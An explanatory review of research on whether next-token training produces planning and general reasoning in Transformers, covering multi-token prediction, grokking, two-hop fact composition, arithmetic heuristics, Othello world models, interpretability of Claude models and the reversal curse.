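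Researchers don't yet know why gradient descent produces this arrangement. On very small graphs, a wide network could store the edges in a lookup table after two steps of training, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The geometric arrangement doesn't save space either, because a path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes. In a simplified network with only an input and an output layer, training with cross-entropy kept mainly the strongest patterns, even when the vectors had room for all of them. The Transformers' maps were less tidy, and the researchers suspect that these models mix geometric memory with a lookup table.

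The result shows that next-token training can teach a model to choose a first step based on a distant goal. But it depends on training repeatedly on the same graph, and the largest graphs also required examples of each edge in both directions. A model given an unfamiliar problem in a prompt has no map of that problem stored in its weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also caution that they tested only artificial graphs, and that results have been mixed when language models must combine stored facts without writing out the steps.

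### Training a model to look further ahead

If teacher forcing fails because each prediction reaches only one token ahead, predicting more of the future should help. In multi-token prediction, the model has several output layers and predicts the next k tokens from the text so far. The loss at position t is the average

−(1/k) Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m = 1 to k

where pₘ is the distribution from output layer m. Developers usually keep teacher forcing, but copying the next edge no longer gives the model all the tokens it has to predict. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in late 2024, used a version of this method.

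Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared multi-token prediction with standard next-token training on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict just one extra token reached 100 per cent accuracy with half a million training examples, while models trained the standard way stayed at 50 per cent however much data they were given. Both wrote one token at a time, so the difference came entirely from training.

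They then used trees that branch at every step, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one and copying is useless. On these trees, standard training improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token prediction mostly stayed ahead. This also fits Frydenlund's account, because each later choice in a tree is a smaller version of the first choice.

Two further tasks were closer to ordinary reasoning. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can reach 24 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In 3-SAT, it has to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The percentage of correct answers was:

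| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard training) | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT was very large, which makes sense because the value of the first variable may depend on every condition in the list. The gain on Countdown was small.

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer Transformer on a graph with two paths of three nodes. The model predicts both the middle node and the goal. The second prediction is easy, because the goal is in the prompt, and in their set-up it trains only the first layer. Once that layer has learned to attend to the goal, the second layer only has to find the node that leads to it. With standard training, the loss doesn't fall until both layers are right at the same time. The proof covers only this small case, but the researchers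 found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model on graphs with five paths.

Next-latent prediction is another way to train a Transformer to look ahead. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small network during training that takes the Transformer's final vector at one position, along with the next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position. That second vector determines the prediction for the token after next, so the first vector has to contain information about that token and, by the same reasoning, about later ones. If the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, each vector is provably a belief state, meaning a summary of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting the rest. The small network isn't needed after training.

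Teoh and colleagues returned to the original path-star set-up with 200,000 examples. Their method, next-latent prediction, solved close to 100 per cent of problems on graphs with two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five nodes and seven paths of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction and two related methods each failed on at least one of these graph types. On Countdown, standard training scored 33.1 per cent. Multi-token prediction scored 57.3 per cent and next-latent prediction 58.7 per cent when both extended eight tokens beyond the next. These scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used different data and training. Most calculation errors were in the last equation, where a model that had made bad choices earlier would write a false equation ending in the target.

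The benefits are much smaller on natural text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On eight language tests, the models averaged 58.8 per cent with standard training, between 58.8 and 59.2 with next-latent prediction, and 58.7 with multi-token prediction. The alternatives were also slightly worse at predicting the next token. Perhaps ordinary text rarely has the structure that makes teacher forcing fail, or perhaps these multiple-choice tests don't require a model to plan an answer. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more.

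### Do large language models plan anyway?

When a Transformer is trained on next-token prediction, the gradient from a later token's loss also flows back through attention and changes how the model computes the vectors at earlier positions. Training can therefore reward computation at one position that helps only with later predictions. This contradicts a common assumption in this debate, that the loss trains each position only for its own prediction.

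Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tested how much models prepare for later tokens in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They compared ordinary Transformers with "myopic" ones, in which they blocked the gradient from later tokens to earlier positions. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training taught the model to compute results before it needed them. On natural language, the myopic models performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. The information that helps predict the present token seems to be mostly the same as what helps predict later ones, although preparing specifically for later tokens became more important in larger models.

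The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) concludes that models actively plan ahead, based partly on evidence that they internally represent concepts spanning several tokens. But a model can represent a person's full name without that representation influencing any choice it makes before the name appears. Better evidence of planning comes from words whose form depends on a later word.

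English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the word that follows. A model naming someone who studies the stars should write "an" if its next word will be "astronomer". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this choice, and a similar one between "is" and "are", to look for planned words inside models. In one check, the researchers supplied the article and recorded which noun the model wrote next. With the correct article, models generally produced the expected noun more than 60 per cent of the time. With the wrong article, the best models still produced it 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so they sometimes wrote the intended noun even when it was ungrammatical. Small models could also complete the sentences, so their weaker planning did not come from an inability to do the task. In some cases, however, the researchers found no internal trace of the expected word.

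Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes planning over a whole line of verse. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They looked inside the model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

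When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the features were guiding what the model wrote and weren't just a by-product of the first line.

Anthropic had trained this model further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the next-token loss. Planning a rhyme is also less demanding than the path-star task in one respect. A model can recall words that rhyme with "grab it" from its weights, much as the models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues could use a graph they had stored. In the path-star task, it must trace a new chain of connections before writing its first word.

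## Do trained models carry out general procedures or rely on shortcuts?

Two models can give the same answers on a test but compute them differently, so researchers also look inside trained models for the mechanism that produces the answers. Under the working definition of general reasoning, a mechanism counts as a general procedure only if the model's answers depend on it, so that changing an intermediate result inside the model changes the answer to match. It must also work on combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, and on larger problems if the task has any. Reasoning across subjects further requires that other tasks can use the mechanism or its results, since a mechanism can be general for addition without being available for anything else.

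### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found one of the clearest examples in small Transformers that had only attention layers. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later continues with "Marie" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Curie":

1. In an earlier layer, a head at every position attends to the position just before it and copies information about that token. The position of "Curie" now holds a record that "Marie" came before it.
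2. In a later layer, the query at the second "Marie" matches the keys of positions with such a record, so the head attends to "Curie".
3. The same head copies "Curie" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

The head in the later layer, called the induction head, needs at least one layer below it because it searches through information that an earlier head has to write first. The earlier head is probably useful by itself, since two preceding words predict the next one better than one does. Gradient descent can therefore find the mechanism in two stages, each of which lowers the loss.

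Elhage and colleagues also gave their models random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Knowing which words belong together doesn't help with such a sequence, yet the induction heads still found the right token to copy. The mechanism therefore works on combinations that never occurred in training, and the model can use it on any text with repetition. It becomes less reliable when "Marie" has occurred many times with different surnames. Kraus and colleagues identified this kind of repetition as an obstacle to length generalisation. An induction head is a general procedure, but it performs only one lookup, so it is at most a component of reasoning.

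### How a general method can replace memorised answers

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network, a one-layer Transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums.

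The network learned to place the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines two numbers with a formula from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

With the matching formula for the sine, it can give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. But with k = 1, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is further away on another.

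Nanda and colleagues measured how much of this method the network had built at each point in training. During the first 1,400 or so passes through the data, the network mostly memorised. Over the next 8,000, the circular method grew steadily, but accuracy on new sums remained poor because the memorised answers interfered. The network then discarded those answers, and accuracy rose sharply. Weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks all weights, drove the shift from memorised answers to the circular method, because the circular method fits the data with smaller weights.

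The network's circular method works for all 12,769 sums modulo 113, and removing its components ruins the answers. But there are no larger sums modulo 113, so the experiment can't test whether gradient descent would find a method that works for numbers of any size. The network also trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, unlike a language model in pretraining.

### Two facts in a row

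*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied grokking in a task closer to ordinary reasoning. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing any steps. The model has to identify Michelle, called the bridge entity, without mentioning her.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step combinations of 38,000 of these facts, while the other 2,000 appeared only on their own. After about 14,000 training steps, the network fitted the training data but got at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all new combinations of the 38,000 facts right. On combinations of the other 2,000,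 its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues applied the network's final output matrix to vectors from intermediate layers to see which token each vector most resembled. They also replaced individual vectors with vectors from a different question and recorded how often the answer changed. The lower five layers looked up the first fact and produced the bridge entity, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact.

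A fact has to be stored in the layers that use it. The lower layers stored all 40,000 facts, but the upper layers needed their own copies, and training rewarded storing a copy there only if the fact served as the second step in some training example. For the 2,000 isolated facts, the network still found the right bridge entity, but the upper layers had no second fact to look up.

This account also explains the grokking. In one experiment, memorising the training set's roughly 274,000 combinations along with the single facts meant storing about 314,000 items, while the general procedure needed at most two copies of every fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the smaller store, and the general procedure's advantage grows with the number of combinations per fact. When Wang and colleagues raised that number to 18, the network got 96.7 per cent of new combinations right even before it had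 fully fitted the training data. Grokking therefore doesn't always require extreme repetition, which makes it more relevant to ordinary pretraining.

The same kind of network fully succeeded at comparing two entities, for example by age, even with facts it had never used in a comparison. It can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. The failure is therefore specific to cases where the network must use facts one after the other.

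Later studies dispute how fundamental the problem is. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights across layers helped, because every layer then has access to the same facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports closing the gap in a controlled task with an unchanged architecture, just by presenting the single facts differently in training. The isolated facts had to appear in a form suitable for the second step, and the facts from which the network learned to combine had to share that form. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It finds that when the facts are familiar, networks follow the same path through their layers before and after grokking, and it questions whether the finished circuit transfers to new facts. Some models may also lack a clear division between lower and upper layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning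 in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) discusses evidence that the answer can become readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found carries out a real two-step procedure, but it isn't general because it works only for facts that training has already combined with others. Writing down the bridge entity avoids this problem because the lower layers can then look up the second fact. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis of storage capacity by Johnston and Belrose that reaches the same conclusion. They found that a model often has to learn each fact twice unless it writes out the intermediate steps.

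Large language models combine some facts without writing out the intermediate step. In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so a two-step procedure and a memorised association both contributed to the answer. Because the example is famous, it can't show whether the model could do the same with two facts that nobody had ever connected.

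### How language models add and subtract

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, did not solve arithmetic problems with a general procedure such as long addition, which is short and works for numbers of any size. The models had no special training in arithmetic, and each number in the problems, such as "226 − 68 =", was a single token.

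They first identified the parts of the model that matter by replacing the output of one part at a time with its output on a different problem. A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right. (A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside a feed-forward layer.)

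Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns. No single neuron picked out the answer, 158, but their combined contributions gave it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. The patterns appeared early in training and explained most of the model's accuracy even then, so they did not replace an earlier, more systematic method.

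Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a more orderly version of the same idea. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum roughly, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ends in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to give 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

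Both studies found that these models combine several partial results in parallel instead of working through the digits in order, but some of the parts are more general than others. The rule that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5 holds for whole numbers of any size. Anthropic's researchers found the same features active in texts that were not written as sums, such as one where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 is less general because it does not help with results outside that range.

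Neither mechanism is just a table of answers. About 500,000 additions of whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000, far more than the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined for each operation. The rules therefore cover many sums that the model may never have encountered. But they aren't a procedure for adding numbers of any length, because they contain no step that the model could repeat for each additional digit. One would expect this if training reinforces every rule that makes some answers more probable, and a forward pass uses many neurons but few layers.

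### Boards and orbits

Researchers have also tested whether a model that predicts sequences learns a representation of the system that generates them, often called a world model. The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. The lists don't include which discs each move turns over, so the model had to either work out the state of the board or predict moves without it.

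Li's team trained small networks to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal vectors, and the readings were mostly right. That alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, so the team edited the vectors to change the reading on one square, for example from black to white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model was not just recalling similar games. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear function of the vectors is enough to read the board if the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

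In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a different test and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They argued that a model which has learned a world model should use it when learning something new from a few examples. For Othello, they assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its guesses for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model generalises by board, it should guess the same label for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often guess different labels for lists that lead to different boards.

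Both measures run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. On the first, a Transformer scored 0.70 with or without pretraining on Othello. On the second, pretraining lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.62. The pretrained models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board, the models often produced one with some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the true board.

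Both teams studied Othello, so their conclusions differ mainly because their tests did. Li's team showed that the model's move predictions depend on an internal board, while Vafa's showed that the model doesn't automatically use that board when it is trained on a new task. Both can be true, because further training on 100 examples can draw on any information in the vectors, including the set of legal moves, which is particularly prominent. Vafa's team also cites a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello model works out the board with many separate heuristics, so an accurate world model can be the product of narrow rules.

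In their main experiment, the researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned formulas such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

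However, a model can predict these orbits without representing gravity, by working out each planet's ellipse from its past positions and continuing it. The orbits were perfect ellipses, as Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. A planet's own mass also doesn't affect its path in such a simulation. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the further training, and they obtained similar results with pairs of bodies of comparable mass.

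Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token, so the model began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after 20 billion training tokens, its token vectors represented space only imprecisely (R² = 0.86), which makes it difficult to calculate a force from a distance.

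Liu and colleagues therefore trained small Transformers on exact coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more robust. When the input was the last 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from the internal vectors with an R² of 0.998, and the force with only about 0.9. When the input was just the last two positions, the force could be read with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Newton's method computes each new position from the two before it, so two positions are enough for that method, but they give little basis for fitting a curve.

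This is only indirect evidence about next-token prediction, because these networks learned by minimising squared errors on coordinates. Liu and colleagues also read quantities from the vectors without editing them, so they haven't shown that the predictions depend on the force. Their most useful result is that the networks with more past positions, which fitted ellipses, predicted better over long stretches. Training for accurate prediction therefore didn't favour Newton's account. Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure for a single planet around a star, but it would fail if a third body disturbed the orbit, and it doesn't describe forces.

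### Learning cause and effect

A common objection to learning from text is that prediction captures correlations and not causes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that state how each variable depends on others and on random noise. These models can be used to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose Y = 2X + noise, and we observe X = 1 and Y = 2.5. The noise must have been 0.5, so if X had been 3, Y would have been 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.5. Answering requires knowing the equation, working out the noise and recalculating with the new value.

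According to a thread by Butkus (2025), Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a Transformer to predict text about roughly 59,000 causal models, each defined by ten weights with three possible values. Some of the text listed noisy measurements taken after someone had set a variable to a chosen value, and the rest gave answers to counterfactual questions. For some causal models, the training text included measurements but no counterfactual answers, yet the network could still answer counterfactual questions about them. It must have combined an equation learned from the measurements with a method of calculation learned from counterfactual answers about other models. The researchers could also read a causal model's weights from the network's residual stream, and editing the weights there changed the network's answers predictably.

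This is among the best evidence that next-token prediction can produce a general procedure, since the network's answers depend on an internal model and it applies the method to cases where it never saw the method used. However, all the causal models had the same small size, so it is unknown whether the method would work with more variables. The training text was also unusually informative because it included interventions and many worked counterfactuals. *CausalNTP* (2026) finds that standard next-token training isn't enough to learn causal predictors when the order of the variables differs between training and use. It identifies counterfactual examples in the training data as the most important ingredient. The two results are compatible, because Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network was trained on many counterfactual examples, though none for the causal models in the test.

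### A shared format for intermediate results

A format that many operations can read would let a model combine operations without learning a separate connection for each pair. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports finding such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once.

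The researchers measured how small changes to the residual stream affect the model's scores for each word, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction in the residual stream for every word in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point, not necessarily next. Around 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the residual stream.

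The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activated "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals had to happen earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal to look up the number, rather than the direction for "ant" simply containing some of "6". In a calculation with several steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings at successively later layers.

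Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether different operations use the same vector. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. So operations share this format to a considerable extent, but many either don't use it or use it in a form that these vectors don't capture. The method covers only concepts that a single token can name.

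Other abilities don't depend on the shared format. When the model had to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same exchange, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active word directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but left multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification almost unaffected. A model can therefore do well on many language tasks without the part that combines intermediate results.

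This is stronger evidence of reasoning than a readable board, because several tasks use the same intermediate result and their answers change accordingly when it changes. But a shared format solves only part of the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because their network also passed the right bridge entity to its upper layers and failed because the second fact was missing there. The format also doesn't remove the limit on how many steps fit into one forward pass. The calculations that models did without writing out their working in these tests had two or three steps. On school mathematics problems, removing the word directions hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately.

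Like the rhyme experiment, most of these tests used models that had further training after next-token prediction, so they don't isolate its effect. When the researchers compared one model with its base version, they found that the later training had added reactions from the assistant's point of view, such as concern about a user's safety while the model was still processing the message.

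## Which reasoning failures are blamed on the training method, and which have lasted?

A model that learns from human text learns which phrases are common, and this can mislead it when the right answer is an uncommon phrase. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would fail. They chose tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer, so the answer's probability as English text shouldn't matter.

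### Improbable answers

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". The researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make less probable versions, then shuffled the words in those versions to make very improbable ones. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones.

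Bayes' rule suggests why. A model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Suppose a model has only partly learned the cipher. It gives the message a probability of 0.9 if the right sentence is the answer, and 0.1 if a similar but wrong sentence is. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying each probability by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 for the right sentence and 2 for the wrong one, so the model gives the wrong sentence a probability of 69 per cent. If the model had fully learned the cipher, the 0.1 would be zero and the frequencies would no longer matter. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately, and they claim only that improbable answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible.

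GPT-4 made similar errors on rare tasks. A cipher that shifts letters by 12 places is no more complex than rot-13, which shifts them by 13, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. Given the same sentence in the shift-by-12 cipher, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

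McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to next-word prediction because it is by far the longest phase of training. But the argument from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on predicting from left to right. A model trained to fill in blanks in the same text would also favour common sentences when it was unsure of the rule. So the results are better evidence about learning from the statistics of text than about the next-token loss in particular.

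A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. Its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. The difference returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", the model sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

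A later cipher test, *CipherBank* (2025), found that all the models it tested on two of its ciphers often decoded names incorrectly. These errors fit the same pattern, since the rest of a sentence rarely reveals a name, but they could have other causes.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models that learn a fact in one order during training often can't recall it in the other. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. The researchers invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and trained GPT-3 further on 30 versions of each. Given a description, the model could supply the name 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had come first. In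 the second case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one, even though the training data included other facts in both orders.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a parent of 79 per cent of celebrities, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. That test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in the training data. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they don't lack the logical rule.

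Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure through the gradient. In the simplest case, a model has one weight Θ[A, B] for the score of token B after token A, and another weight Θ[B, A] for the reverse. Training on "A B" gives these gradients:

∂L/∂Θ[A, B] = p(B | A) − 1

∂L/∂Θ[B, A] = 0

The first weight rises and the second stays where it was, because it plays no part in predicting B. If the tokens have long random vectors instead of separate weights, the two directions influence each other, but only weakly. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for such a model,

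(reversal loss now) / (reversal loss at the start) ≥ ((training loss now) / (training loss at the start))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, training could reduce its loss to a thousandth and the reversal loss would still be at least 93 per cent of what it was. The theorem holds even if the training data give every other fact in both orders.

Whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can also recall it in reverse depends on how it stores facts. In the simplest form of the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, the score for a pair is the dot product of two vectors, which is the same in both directions. But for their largest graphs, training had to include the edges in both directions, so real models don't learn the reverse automatically.

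Reversing every sentence would be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues note that a loss that treated both directions alike might teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. Berglund and colleagues argue, however, that facts which occur in one order in real text tend to occur in the other as well, so a good predictor should learn to expect the reversed order. On this view, reversing facts would lower the loss, and models fail because gradient descent doesn't find a way to do it.

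The cause does not have to be next-token prediction as such. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a model trained to fill in blanks scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the part of the training that makes the difference. They compared standard training with blank-filling and with a hybrid method, in which the model reads a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out and then predicts the full sentence one token at a time. The percentage of correct reversals was:

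| Facts | Standard training | Blank-filling | Blanked copy, then next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities, model trained from scratch | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 |

The model trained from scratch had seen all but 200 of 20,000 facts in both directions, but standard training still didn't teach it to reverse those 200. When the researchers never blanked out the first entity of a sentence, reversal accuracy also fell to zero for the other two methods. So reversal depends on whether training ever makes the model predict A from B, and a next-token loss can do that if the input has the right form. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reversal without changing the loss by also training on text in reverse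 order with names kept intact.

Neither method seems to teach the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. In the models Coda-Forno and colleagues trained, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear test showed no consistent step from one to the other. The models apparently stored each direction as a separate fact, although the linear test can't rule out a more complicated connection.

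### Reversal in current models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the original passage, and almost all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Without writing a chain of thought first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reverse questions. With a chain of thought, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

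When the models could choose from several answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two entities in both directions but fail to recall the association in one of them. A simpler explanation is that the options let a model answer using only the direction it learned. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, a model can start from "Oasis" and recall where the band first played. A model that thinks first could do the same by listing bands and checking each one.

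Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, used this kind of check deliberately. They had open models with 7 to 8 billion weights pick a person's child from a list of names. For the actress Susana Dosamantes, choosing the name most probable after hers gave Diego Luna. Choosing the name after which hers was most probable gave the right answer, Paulina Rubio. On facts that one of the models had shown it knew from child to parent, scoring from child to parent gave the right child 90.7 per cent of the time. Scoring from parent to child gave 75.2 per cent, even after a correction for how common each name was. Without that correction, over 90 per cent of the errors were names more common than the right one, so the reversal curse and the preference for probable answers partly overlap.

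If the models' probabilities were consistent with each other, Bayes' rule would make both methods choose the same name. Seo and Lim also trained small models to name the child. Those that received no parent-to-child answers stayed below 3 per cent accuracy, including models trained to predict words in any order. The reversal gap in large models has become much smaller, but training on only one direction still produces a failure nearly as severe as the original.

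### Changed numbers and new symbols

A procedure for solving a word problem should work whatever names and numbers the problem contains. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and by adding irrelevant information. Both changes lowered models' scores. A question with irrelevant information might say that Maria picked 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and that four of them were small. The total is 27, but a model that has learned to use every number in a question might subtract 4 and answer 23.

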